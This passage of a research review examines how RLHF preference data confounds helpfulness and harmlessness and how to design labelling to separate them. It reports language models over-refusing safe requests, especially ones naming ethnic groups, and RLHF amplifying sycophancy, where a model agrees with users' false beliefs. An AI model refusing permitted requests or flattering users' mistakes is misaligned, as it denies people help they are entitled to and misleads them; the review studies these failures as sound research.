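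An audit of the original data gives more direct evidence about sampling. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) found that the helpfulness and harmlessness halves had almost no topics in common. The helpfulness half covered subjects such as cooking, history and holidays, while the harmlessness half included digital piracy, alcohol and relationships. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more frequent in the harmlessness half, and "young" and "American" were more frequent in the helpfulness half.

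The researchers also read about 4,200 conversations, a random tenth of the harmlessness half, and classified the responses that counted as harmless. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning they declined for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by misunderstanding the request or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and had been preferred only because the alternative was worse. One researcher classified each conversation, so the exact shares are uncertain, but acceptable responses were clearly a minority.

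Confusion and harmlessness go together in pairs where crowdworkers judge an insult more harmful than a nonsensical reply. A reward model trained on these choices may therefore learn that confused replies are good, even though the crowdworkers expressed no liking for nonsense.

Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older language models directly on the preference data, without a separate reward model. They then tested the models on XSTest, which contains unsafe requests and safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. Models trained only on the helpfulness half of the data almost never refused. Models trained on both halves refused 44% to 63% of the unsafe requests, but also 16% to 34% of the safe ones.

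Refusal rates for safe requests varied widely with the group mentioned. One model refused 92% of safe requests containing "African American" and 30% of those containing "young". It had apparently learned to treat some identity terms as signs of danger, though no crowdworker had asked for this. Removing all training examples with identity terms in the request cut this model's refusals of safe XSTest requests from 34% to 23%, but the model also refused fewer unsafe ones. The test may overstate refusals, since refusals were identified by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which could also appear in replies that apologised for not understanding.

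Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers often treat the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness as unavoidable when part of it results from poor data and oversimplified objectives. They accept that some conflict is real, since complete instructions for killing someone cannot be harmless. The evidence supports both points. Refusing a safe question because it mentions an ethnic group makes the answer less helpful without making anyone safer, so this failure comes from the data. Researchers cannot use the dataset to measure how much of one attribute people would give up for the other when the conflict is real, because it contains no overall labels and no pairs that people judged on both attributes.

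### Training one reward model on both halves

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied how learning from both halves of the same dataset affects a single reward model. They trained each of six small language models once on helpfulness, once on harmlessness and once on both, and repeated this with three random seeds, giving 54 reward models. They conclude that reward models trained on both often do worse than those trained on a single objective. The table gives average accuracies on some of their tests.

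| Test | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests, where a refusal is better | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| Safe requests that look unsafe, where an answer is better | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
| Ordinary chat questions (easy AlpacaEval pairs) | 87.4% | 17.8% | 88.4% |
| Pairs designed so that the worse answer looks better (one LLMBar set) | 23.5% | 74.3% | 21.4% |

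In the first two rows, the mixed models did worse than the better specialist on each test. But the specialists succeeded mostly because those trained on harmlessness nearly always favoured a refusal and those trained on helpfulness nearly always favoured an answer. Only the mixed models had learned to distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones, and they averaged 75% over the two rows, compared with about 52% for each kind of specialist.

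The same problem affects the paper's main measure, retention. Of the test items that at least one specialist gets right, retention is the share that the mixed model also gets right. It averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tests and 0.62 on harmlessness tests, which Tanwar and Atanasova describe as low. But when one specialist prefers refusals and the other prefers answers, at least one of them will be right about nearly every item. Retention is then nearly the same as the mixed model's accuracy, which averaged 61% on the harmlessness tests.

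Judging from the last two rows of the table, the specialists seem to have learned nearly opposite preferences. Tanwar and Atanasova think that training on harmlessness made models more resistant to answers that only look helpful. Another possibility is that these models simply scored full, polished answers lower. This would explain why they did well when the polished answer was the wrong one and badly on ordinary chat questions. We would also expect this tendency from training on a dataset in which many of the "harmless" replies were failures.

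The researchers then identified the neurons, or individual network units, that were most active for each objective. About half of these neurons were shared by both kinds of specialist model, compared with 30% expected by chance. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons specific to one objective lowered it by about one point at most.

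To test whether the shared neurons served both objectives in the same way, Tanwar and Atanasova copied the neurons' activity from each specialist into the mixed model. They scored the result +1 if both copies changed the mixed model's accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tests, the average was −0.5, compared with +0.38 for randomly chosen neurons. On helpfulness tests, it was −0.04. This is some evidence that the objectives compete for the same neurons, but almost all of it comes from the harmlessness tests.

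These results come from small models trained on one dataset, and the competition they show may reflect that dataset's unusual sampling. Bai and colleagues found that the mixture affected larger reward models less. When the researchers gave errors on harmlessness ten times the weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in their smallest model and by 1.5% in their largest. They suggest that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones.

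### How training amplifies a small bias

A small error in a reward model can have a large effect once developers train an AI system to score highly on it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this happens. Their main example is sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief, but the first part of their analysis applies to any behaviour.

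Training normally rewards high scores while penalising the system for drifting away from its original behaviour. A number β describes how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the original. At the ideal result of this training, each response's original probability has been multiplied by e^(β × reward) and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Shapira and colleagues prove that

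change in how often a behaviour occurs = covariance of the behaviour with e^(β × reward) / average of e^(β × reward)

Both the covariance and the average are taken over the responses that the original system would write. Training makes a behaviour more common if it tends to appear in the original system's higher-scoring responses. Comparing average rewards with and without the behaviour is enough to tell whether training will make it more common when β is small, but when β is large, a few responses with extremely high scores can dominate and may reverse the direction of the change.

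Suppose an AI system originally agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and every agreeing response gets a reward 0.2 higher than every correcting one. This gap corresponds to labellers preferring agreement in 55% of comparisons. After training, the system agrees 23% of the time with a β of 1, 65% with a β of 10, and 93% with a β of 20, so a slight preference in the labels can become the system's usual behaviour. Bai and colleagues used a penalty equivalent to a β of 1,000, although real training probably stops well short of the optimum these figures assume.

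The theorem does not depend on why the behaviour is associated with higher reward. Labellers may want the behaviour or may have misjudged it, or they may have judged everything correctly while the reward model did not distinguish the behaviour from something else that usually accompanied it in the pairs. Training will make the behaviour more common in all of these cases. Its frequency can change only a little if the original system almost always or almost never behaves that way, because training can only shift probability between responses that the system already produces.

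Shapira and colleagues then ask which labels create the difference in reward. Only labels that compare an agreeing response with a correcting one can create it. Comparing two agreeing responses shows which is better written, but not whether agreement is better than correction. For a labeller who likes both agreement and accuracy, the mixed comparisons are conflict pairs.

Whether the reward model favours agreement or correction on average depends on the labellers' log-odds of choosing agreement, averaged across these pairs. This average can point the opposite way from the majority preference. For example, if labellers choose agreement 55% of the time on nine pairs and 5% of the time on a tenth, the log-odds are about 0.2 for each of the nine and −2.9 for the tenth, which average to about −0.1. The reward model will therefore favour correction on average, even though labellers usually choose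 agreement in nine of the ten pairs. This assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can reproduce the labellers' preferences exactly. If the model can't, its reward will still favour the same side as the average log-odds when that average is large compared with the model's errors. In a real dataset with few such pairs, a handful of labels could determine which side the reward favours.

To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they had a language model write 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement received the higher average score on about 30 to 40% of the questions. They then had another model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made the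 selected answer more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest.

The experiment supports the claim that a tilt in the reward predicts the direction of change. It doesn't show that labellers caused the tilt, because the researchers did not examine the human comparisons used to train those reward models. The instructions to endorse or correct may also have changed other qualities of the responses, such as their fluency.

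Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops agreement from becoming more common, which is 0.2 in the example above. Applying the penalty requires reliably detecting both the false belief and the agreement. They have not yet tested the smallest penalty in training.

Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the request judges the replies, because that person may share the mistaken belief. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers both wrote requests and judged replies, as do users who rate replies in a chat product. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a similar problem that involves no mistaken belief. Medical experts ask about specialised topics and like replies full of jargon, so a reward model may learn to favour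 jargon for everyone who asks about those topics. Giving the same requests to other labellers would break the link between the request and the labeller's beliefs or preferences.

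## Choosing response pairs that separate the attributes

A developer who wants to know how labellers trade helpfulness against harmlessness can choose which responses they compare. Random sampling produces few conflict pairs when the two attributes go together, so the developer has to find or write more of them. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the attributes that could influence labellers' choices.
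2. Measure how those attributes go together in the candidate responses.
3. Add conflict pairs.
4. Add pairs that differ in only one attribute.
5. Assign requests to labellers at random.

The list should include attributes that labellers ought to ignore, such as length and tone, because these can still influence their choices. Leaving out an influential attribute can cause omitted-variable bias, though Kobalczyk and van der Schaar accept that nobody could score every response on every attribute that might matter. They suggest asking labellers for short reasons, which could reveal attributes missing from the list. Since people often misjudge what influenced them, these reasons are more useful for extending the list than for estimating weights.

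To measure the correlation, the developer needs scores from someone who can check each attribute, such as a chemist for the kettle replies, because ordinary labellers' ratings would include any halo effect. A sample of 200 replies is enough to estimate a correlation of 0.6 to within about 0.1. The developer should measure the correlation separately for each kind of request, since it differs between them.

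### A two-by-two design

Suppose a chemist sorts 100 replies about descaling kettles into four groups:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 40 | 10 |
| Unhelpful | 10 | 40 |

The correlation between the attributes is 0.6. A conflict pair contains one helpful but unsafe reply and one unhelpful but safe reply. Each of these two groups makes up 10% of replies, so if the developer draws two replies at random from a large pool, the chance of a conflict pair is 2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 2%.

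The next table compares three ways to collect 1,000 pairs. The balanced method draws replies from the four groups equally often and pairs them at random. In the designed set, the developer chooses how many pairs of each kind to include.

| Kind of pair | Random | Balanced | Designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply better on both attributes | 320 | 125 | 0 |
| Conflict pair | 20 | 125 | 400 |
| Differ only in helpfulness | 160 | 250 | 300 |
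| Differ only in harmlessness | 160 | 250 | 300 |
| Same on both attributes | 340 | 250 | 0 |

Balancing the groups gives six times as many conflict pairs as random sampling, and the designed set gives twenty times as many. A developer would need roughly 2.5 times as many random pairs as balanced pairs, and 5.5 times as many as designed pairs, to estimate the gap between the two attribute weights equally well.

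The designed set also makes the weights easy to calculate. Suppose labellers choose the more helpful reply in 219 of the 300 pairs that differ only in helpfulness, and the safer reply in 245 of the 300 that differ only in harmlessness. The log-odds are 1.0 and 1.5, so moving from unsafe to safe has 1.5 times the weight of moving from unhelpful to helpful. If a weighted sum describes these labellers well, the log-odds of choosing the safer reply in a conflict pair should be 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5, which corresponds to 249 of the 400 conflict pairs. A very different count would suggest that a weighted sum does not describe their choices well.

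Conflict pairs alone would not be enough to determine the two weights in this design, because log-odds of 0.5 would fit weights of 1.0 and 1.5 but also weights of 0.1 and 0.6, which imply a very different trade-off rate. The developer should also take half of the harmlessness pairs from helpful replies and half from unhelpful ones, to check whether the two attributes interact.

Both replies in a pair must answer the same request, so the developer has to find the rare combinations of attributes within each request. With two candidate replies per request, only 2% of requests yield a conflict pair, compared with 31% with eight candidates and 66% with 16. Someone then has to sort all the candidates, and sorting mistakes matter most for the rare groups. If a quick screening is 90% accurate on each attribute, only about 53% of the replies classed as helpful but unsafe really are, and both replies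 are correctly classed in only 28% of the apparent conflict pairs. An expert should therefore recheck these pairs before labellers see them.

For dangerous requests, the group sizes are reversed, so conflict pairs are common. The developer instead needs more replies that are both helpful and safe, such as the "hostage negotiator" kind, to compare with bare refusals and harmful instructions.

Better pairs do not correct labellers' misjudgements, but pairs that differ only in harmlessness make them easier to notice. A labeller who overlooks a bleach hazard in a random pair will probably overlook it in a designed one. But if labellers pick the safe version in these pairs 55% of the time and chemists with similar priorities pick it 80% of the time, the labellers are probably missing the harm.

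### Changing one attribute at a time

A developer can edit a response to create a pair that differs in one attribute, rather than searching for one. For example, they could take a neat, safe reply about cleaning a kettle and add a step that uses bleach, keeping the layout, tone and approximate length the same. If labellers choose each version equally often, they have either missed the bleach or don't mind it. The developer could also pair the bleach version with an untidy copy of it, to test whether neatness influences choices when the facts are the same.

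Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend generating two responses to the same request that differ in a single attribute, so that the developer can trace the labellers' choice to that attribute. They adapt a measure called the average marginal component effect. It is the chance that labellers choose the response with the attribute over an otherwise matching response without it, averaged over the combinations of the other attributes. The developer chooses how to weight the combinations, such as equally or by how often each occurs in real responses. A developer who has labels for all the combinations can calculate both averages from them.

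Rewriting works only if the other attributes stay the same. As the sloe gin example showed, asking a model to change its tone can also change the content. A second person should therefore compare the versions on every listed attribute. Editing only one of the two versions can leave traces, such as an awkward sentence, that labellers or the reward model learn to recognise. The developer can reduce this risk by starting from a safe original for half the pairs and an unsafe original for the other half.

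Some attributes cannot be separated by editing. For example, complete instructions for killing someone cannot be made harmless and stay complete. The cell of the two-by-two table for complete, harmless replies will therefore stay empty, but the developer can still compare less detailed instructions with more detailed ones, or with a refusal.

### Deciding who judges which request

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe random assignment across a representative group of labellers as the gold standard. It avoids the problem in their example of medical experts, where the people who ask about a topic also prefer jargon.

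In the designed set above, 20 labellers could each judge 50 pairs: 20 conflict pairs, 15 that differ only in helpfulness and 15 that differ only in harmlessness, all drawn at random from a common pool of requests. The developer should randomise which reply appears on the left, since labellers may favour one side of the screen.

Labellers can still disagree under random assignment. If half of them care mostly about safety and half mostly about helpfulness, the average weights may not describe any of them. The developer can estimate weights for each group by recording relevant characteristics, such as expertise, and making sure that every group sees every kind of pair.

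A randomly chosen labeller may judge a reply less well than the person who wrote the request, for example if the request is about descaling a kettle and the labeller has never owned one. As a compromise, the developer can keep some labels from people who wrote the requests, give the same pairs to randomly chosen labellers, and check whether the two groups choose differently.

### Selecting informative pairs automatically

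When there are many candidates, an algorithm can choose which pairs to send to labellers, a method called active selection. A common version keeps a range of plausible attribute weights and estimates the information gain of each possible comparison, which is how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights.

The two imaginary labellers from the first section have opposite priorities. If the developer thinks each set of weights is equally likely to be correct, one label on the conflict pair in that section's table provides 0.16 of the one bit of information needed to determine which is correct. A label on the pair where one response is better on both attributes provides only 0.002 bits, because both labellers would probably make the same choice. The algorithm would therefore select the conflict pair without anyone having to identify it as one.

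The method performed less well in a test where an irrelevant feature accompanied the real goal. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid-world tasks for this purpose. In three of them, a simulated agent walks to a goal while carrying a glass of water, which ripples as the agent moves and settles when it stops. Successful agents stop at the goal, so a reward model can learn to reward still water, which lets an agent score highly by standing still anywhere.

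The researchers compared their own method, IMPEC, with random pairs and two standard forms of active selection. IMPEC selects one recording of the agent's behaviour at a time, compares it with others until it finds the recording's place in a ranked list, and infers further preferences from the ranking. If A beats B and B beats C, for example, it adds the label that A beats C. Each method had 300 comparisons for the simpler tasks and 600 for the harder ones. The table shows average returns for five runs of each method. Returns are the real reward that agents earned after training on the learned reward.

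| Task | Random pairs | Information gain | Volume removal | IMPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 12.9 | 7.3 | 14.7 | 18.1 |
| Moving obstacles | 7.2 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 11.8 |
| Lava | 8.7 | 13.3 | 9.8 | 17.7 |
| Lava, goal moved | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| Fetch a key | 10.6 | 9.9 | 10.8 | 11.5 |
| Go to a door | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Selecting pairs by information gain gave a lower average than random pairs on four of the six tasks, and neither standard method was significantly better than random pairs on any task. IMPEC's p-values against random pairs were 0.10 or lower on the first four tasks, but only one was below 0.05. In a further test with 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed twice, while random pairs and information gain failed six times each. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong.

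The algorithm could select only from recordings that already existed. If almost every recording of still water shows an agent at the goal, few comparisons can separate the two features. An algorithm choosing among kettle replies would have the same problem if no neat reply contained bleach. Even if some did, the algorithm might not select them, because a reward model that cannot detect the harm is unlikely to be uncertain about it.

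Because IMPEC infers labels, one mistaken comparison can put a recording in the wrong place and create many wrong labels. Labellers with circular preferences would cause the same problem. The researchers tested the method only with fairly low noise.

### Changing the situation

If the existing options cannot separate two attributes, the developer can change the situation that produces those options. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots. The method assumes that a person's reward is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as a route's length and its distance on grass. It samples several plausible sets of weights and plans the best route for each. It then looks for the most informative pair of routes to compare.

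An outer search repeats this process in different environments. On one map, every short route might cross grass, so a person who chooses one could either prefer short routes or not mind grass. Changing some of the grass to gravel creates routes that distinguish these explanations.

Tung and colleagues tested the method in three simulated tasks with ten simulated users each, measuring accuracy as the correlation between the learned and true rewards. CRED reached 0.998 for landing a spacecraft, 0.979 for moving a cup across a table and 0.906 for delivering food. A method that planned routes from its current average estimate of the weights levelled off at about 0.6. Removing either the sampling of different weights or the search over environments made CRED slower or less accurate. Choosing environments at random usually worked worse than searching for informative ones, though random routes in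 random environments were competitive in the delivery task.

The researchers then asked 25 people to answer six comparisons per task with each of three methods.

| Task | CRED | Random routes in random environments | Routes from the average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a cup | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Delivering food | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

These figures are median correlations with the true reward. The differences between CRED and the other methods were all statistically significant except the one between 0.97 and 0.75. Participants also found CRED's comparisons easier. So that the true reward would be known, the researchers had told participants what to prefer, for example to keep the cup away from electronics. The study therefore tested whether the method could recover a preference that participants had been given, and they could see the relevant features on the screen.

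For AI responses, the nearest equivalent of the environment is the request. If a user asks how to descale a kettle before guests arrive in ten minutes, one model may suggest a fast, risky method and another a slow, safe one. Adding the deadline creates a real conflict between attributes that usually agree. None of the tests in *CRED* involved text. With text, the developer would also need reliable measures of the attributes in each new reply.

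### The dispute over unrealistic options

A balanced set contains combinations that labellers rarely see, such as a careful, well-organised kettle reply that recommends a dangerous mixture. Market researchers have long argued about whether such combinations are a problem. In conjoint analysis, they describe products by their attributes, ask people to rate or choose among them, and use the answers to estimate how much weight people give each attribute. They often use orthogonal designs, in which the attributes are uncorrelated.

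Steckel, DeSarbo and Mahajan (1991), in *On the Creation of Acceptable Conjoint Analysis Experimental Designs*, describe an orthogonal design with 18 cars, including five that they treated as unrealistic, such as a 155 mph car that travels 40 miles per gallon. People may respond unnaturally to a car they don't believe in, which could distort the weights estimated from their answers.

Advocates of representative sampling argue that people should judge options like those they will actually meet. Steckel and colleagues list one remedy that does this, which is to sample options from a distribution with the real averages and correlations. This keeps the options believable but makes the weights hard to separate again. They prefer to search for the least correlated design that contains no forbidden combinations. On their scale, 1 means that the attributes are uncorrelated and 0 means that at least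 one can be predicted exactly from the others. Deleting the five unrealistic cars reduced the score to 0.45, while their search found a set of 18 acceptable cars with a score of 0.99. In this example, at least, the search avoided unrealistic cars and kept the attributes almost uncorrelated, though someone still had to decide which cars were unrealistic.

Unrealistic options have done less harm in experiments than critics feared. Green, Helsen and Shandler (1988), in *Conjoint Internal Validity Under Alternative Profile Presentations*, asked 120 business students to rate 32 descriptions of student flats. For one group, rent varied independently of quality, so a squalid flat could be expensive. For a second, rent rose with quality. For a third, rent also rose with quality, and any flat that was worse than another on some attributes was better on at least one other, leaving rent aside. All three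 groups then judged 16 new flats of the third, more realistic kind.

The weights from the unrealistic flats predicted these judgements at least as well as the others. Predicted and actual ratings correlated at 0.56 on average for the first group and 0.43 for each of the other two. The differences were not statistically significant, and with 40 students per group the study could have missed a modest effect. By contrast, an earlier computer simulation by Johnson, Meyer and Ghose suggested that weights learned from orthogonal designs predict poorly when every option has some advantage over the others.

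The researchers also could not estimate a separate weight for rent from the second and third groups' data, because they had calculated rent from the quality of the flat. They could use those data to predict which realistic flats people would like, but not how much extra rent people would accept for a quieter building.

Moore and Holbrook (1990), in *Conjoint Analysis on Objects with Environmentally Correlated Attributes*, ran three experiments comparing an orthogonal design with one that kept some of the real-world correlation between the attributes. They examined how realistic the options seemed and how well the results predicted people's judgements. They concluded that correlated attributes "may pose fewer problems in practice than in theory".

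The balanced design is better for a developer who wants to learn the trade-off rate. Training an AI system against a reward model can also produce combinations that were rare when labelling began, so their rarity at that time is a weak reason to leave them out. The developer should still exclude combinations that make no sense, as Steckel and colleagues did.

Representative sampling is better for measuring how labellers behave in ordinary work, including how often they miss a harm or rely on neat formatting. Students in the conjoint experiments read each attribute from a list, but labellers have to detect it in a text, and they may start reading more carefully after meeting several polished but dangerous replies in a balanced batch. That would improve the training labels but make labellers look more reliable than they are with everyday replies. A developer can train on a balanced set and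 measure ordinary errors on a separate random sample.

### Asking for the best of three

Pairwise choices lack some information however well the developer selects the pairs. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, MIT, 2025) studies correlation between the utilities of different options, meaning the values a person gives to them. Two options have correlated utilities if people who like one more than average also tend to like the other more than average.

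Correlation between the utilities of replies is different from correlation between attributes, which depends on the replies and not on people's tastes. For example, two long replies might have correlated utilities because some people like detail and others don't. Pairwise choices can still reveal the average weights on helpfulness and harmlessness if the pairs vary enough.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues assume that the utilities of the options follow a joint normal distribution across people. They prove that with three or more options, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations fit the same pairwise choices. In the simplest case, people like three replies equally on average, and every pair splits 50 to 50 whatever the correlations.

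Asking labellers to choose the best of three replies reveals the difference. Suppose replies A and B are long, C is short, and all three have the same average utility and the same variance. If their utilities are independent, each reply wins a third of the time. If A and B have a correlation of 0.8 and C is independent of both, C wins 43% of the time, because people who dislike long replies tend to reject both A and B. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices are enough to recover the averages and correlations for any number of options, apart from the arbitrary zero point and scale of the utilities.

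The number of choices needed grows roughly with the square of the number of options. This is manageable for a menu but not for a dataset of a million different replies, unless the model can generalise from their features.

In one simulation with equal averages and strong correlations, the researchers used each person's ranking of four options to predict their choice between two others. A model trained on best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for the same kind of model trained on pairs. With real ratings of films, jokes and sushi, best-of-three training improved on pairwise training by up to about five percentage points, but hardly improved on a standard model that ignores correlation. The researchers attribute the smaller benefit to strong average preferences in the data, with some options more popular with almost everyone.

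Adding a third option can also change how people judge the first two. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 70% of people prefer a trip to Paris and 30% a trip to London, both with free coffee. The same London trip is then offered without coffee. Hardly anyone should want it, but it can raise the share choosing London with coffee to, say, 40%, because that trip is now clearly better than one of the alternatives. In labelling, a clumsy copy of the neat kettle reply might make the neat one more attractive.

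Correlated utilities cannot explain this increase. If each person's utilities stay fixed, adding an option can reduce the number of people who choose London with coffee but cannot raise it. Anyone who fits a model that assumes fixed utilities would have to explain the shift incorrectly, perhaps as a correlation.

De Peuter and colleagues built a model of choice that allows for such effects. It assumes that people have a rough sense of each option's overall value and also notice, with occasional mistakes, which option is better on each attribute. The model predicted people's choices among three hotels better than the Bradley-Terry model did. It also did better at inferring a ranking of voting districts from people's judgements of which of two districts was more compact. Agreement with rankings collected separately was 0.62 (1 means identical order), compared with 0.16 for the Bradley-Terry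 model. Asking people to compare only two options therefore does not remove every error in what a model infers from their choices.

These tests used options with a short list of measured attributes. De Peuter and colleagues note that applying the model directly to AI responses would ignore the work of reading and interpreting them. Pairs are still simpler for most developers, but best-of-three questions are worth considering for learning how preferences differ between people. To check for context effects, a developer can show all three replies to some randomly chosen labellers and only two of them to others. If a reply wins a larger share of choices among three than between two, and the difference is too large to be chance, the extra reply has changed how labellers judge it.

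## Choosing what to ask the labeller

Developers usually ask labellers which response in a pair is better overall. They could instead ask about each attribute separately, ask for reasons, give labellers training or extra facts, or ask how much of one attribute people would give up for another. Each option reduces some labelling errors but not others, and the choice also determines who sets the trade-off rate between attributes.

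### An overall label with written guidance

A developer can keep the single overall label and tell labellers how to resolve conflicts between attributes. OpenAI did this with InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe. The company hired about 40 contractors. For the final evaluation of its models, it told them that being harmless and truthful mattered more than being helpful in most tasks. They were to prefer the more helpful response only if three conditions held:

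- It was much more helpful than the other response.
- It was only slightly less truthful or harmless.
- The task was not in a high-stakes area, such as medical advice or loan applications.

In borderline cases, labellers had to ask themselves which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

Under this rule, the trade-off rate depends on the request and the size of the loss, so a weighted sum with fixed weights cannot represent it. But labellers still had to decide what counted as "much" and "slightly", so both they and OpenAI determined the rate.

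The training labels followed the opposite priority. OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness first when they compared responses for the reward model, although Ouyang and colleagues write that they really cared about truthfulness and harmlessness. Putting harmlessness first would have required teaching the model to refuse some requests. The researchers had not settled how to do that, because acceptable risk varies between applications and the model might start refusing innocuous requests. Their reward model therefore learned a trade-off between helpfulness and the other two criteria that they did not endorse as a final standard. Anyone who reuses preference data should find out what the labellers were told to prioritise.

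OpenAI also dropped a question about whether a response was "potentially harmful", because labellers had to speculate too much about how people would use the response. It instead asked narrower questions, such as whether the response contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. Narrow questions leave labellers less room to rely on a general impression, but they miss any harm they don't cover.

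Written guidance can change how much weight labellers give to an attribute, but it doesn't help them perceive the attribute. The labeller in the earlier illustration sees half of the variation in harmlessness and infers the rest from helpfulness (k and b are both 0.5). Suppose the developer tells this labeller to give harmlessness a weight of 0.8 and helpfulness a weight of 0.4. Even if the labeller follows the instruction exactly, the reward model learns weights of 0.4 for harmlessness and 0.6 for helpfulness, so harmlessness counts two thirds as much as helpfulness instead of twice as much.

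A rule of this kind is easy to write, but its effect is uncertain because Ouyang and colleagues report no comparison between labels collected with and without it.

### Separate labels in Safe RLHF

Separate labels spare labellers from resolving the conflict at all. Dai and colleagues tried this in 2023 with Alpaca-7B, a small language model that newer ones have long since overtaken. Their method, Safe RLHF, asked labellers for three kinds of judgement:

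1. Decide whether each response is safe, by checking it against 14 categories of harm such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. A response is safe only if it poses no risk in any category.
2. Rank the responses for helpfulness.
3. Rank the same responses for harmlessness.

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels together train a cost model, which gives more harmful responses a higher cost. For a pair in which response A is more harmful than response B, the loss is

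loss = −log σ(C(A) − C(B)) − log σ(s(A) × C(A)) − log σ(s(B) × C(B))

Here C is the cost, σ is the logistic function, and s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term pushes the cost of A above the cost of B. The other two push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it, as if labellers had compared each response with an imaginary one on the borderline between safe and unsafe. This gives the cost a fixed zero point, which an ordinary reward model lacks, so a cost of 2 indicates an unsafe response whatever the request.

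Training then looks for the highest average reward that keeps the average cost below a limit. In practice, it maximises

average reward − λ × (average cost − limit)

and keeps adjusting λ, which rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. With λ at 2, the system would give up two points of reward to reduce the cost by one point, so λ is the trade-off rate. The developer sets it indirectly by choosing the limit, which was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two.

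A limit on average cost does not guarantee that each response is safe. Nine responses with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of +5 average −3.1, which satisfies a limit of −3 even though the last response is clearly unsafe. Dai and colleagues would have preferred a limit on every response, but it was hard to enforce with reinforcement learning.

After three rounds, the share of harmful responses to the test requests fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model higher than the original on both helpfulness and harmlessness. By the usual formula for such ratings, it would win about 89% of comparisons with the original on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

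The researchers also tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. The lowest and highest weights improved one attribute at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but smaller gains than the adjustable weight. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, with harmlessness instructions to favour responses that followed the user's request and, once a response was safe, to look for more helpful information. The harmlessness scores therefore partly measured helpfulness. A developer who writes separate questions should check the definitions in them for this kind of overlap.

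### What the agreement figures show

To test the benefit of separate questions, Dai and colleagues also collected overall labels for responses from the first round. Labellers agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% on the overall label. In spot checks, researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels but fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

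The improvement is moderate. If every labeller had the same chance p of giving the more popular answer on every pair, two labellers would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The three agreement rates would then imply that p is 81% for helpfulness, 79% for safety and 74% for the overall label.

Part of the improvement may come from the question labellers are asked. Two people can see the same harm in a response and still disagree about whether its helpfulness makes up for it. Asking for separate labels removes this disagreement without making anyone's perception more accurate.

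A halo effect can raise agreement between labellers. If every labeller copied their helpfulness answer into the harmlessness question, they would agree on harmlessness as often as they agree on helpfulness, which is 69.00% of the time, compared with the 66.53% they actually reached on safety. The labels would then contain no independent information about harmlessness. Labellers who all take neat formatting as a sign of safety would also agree. Agreement alone therefore cannot show how often labellers infer one attribute from another.

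Agreement rates among OpenAI's labellers are another reason for caution. Labellers who had passed a screening test, which partly measured how well they spotted sensitive content, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a second group that had taken no such test.

In early discussions with the labelling team for Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues learned that workers might also have trouble understanding "artificially decoupled preference dimensions", meaning separate questions about each attribute. They wrote two guides with examples and kept only the 70 of about 200 candidates whose answers matched the researchers' at least 90% of the time. This process may have taught labellers to separate the attributes, but it also favoured people who judged as the researchers did. Separate questions alone are not enough, since Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers marked off-topic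 responses as false despite instructions to judge each error separately.

The system trained on overall labels became much more helpful but improved less on harmlessness than the one trained with Safe RLHF. The first system also had no cost model or limit on cost, so this comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the labels.

### Giving each attribute to different people

One possible remedy for the halo effect is to have one person judge helpfulness and another judge harmlessness. The person judging harmlessness then has no helpfulness rating of their own to match.

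A simple model shows how much this could achieve. Suppose that the two attributes are unrelated in the responses, and that each rating is the sum of three independent parts:

- the real level of the attribute, with a variance of 1
- an impression that all labellers share, for example from a neat layout, with a variance of 0.3
- a personal impression, for example from liking the tone, with a variance of 0.3

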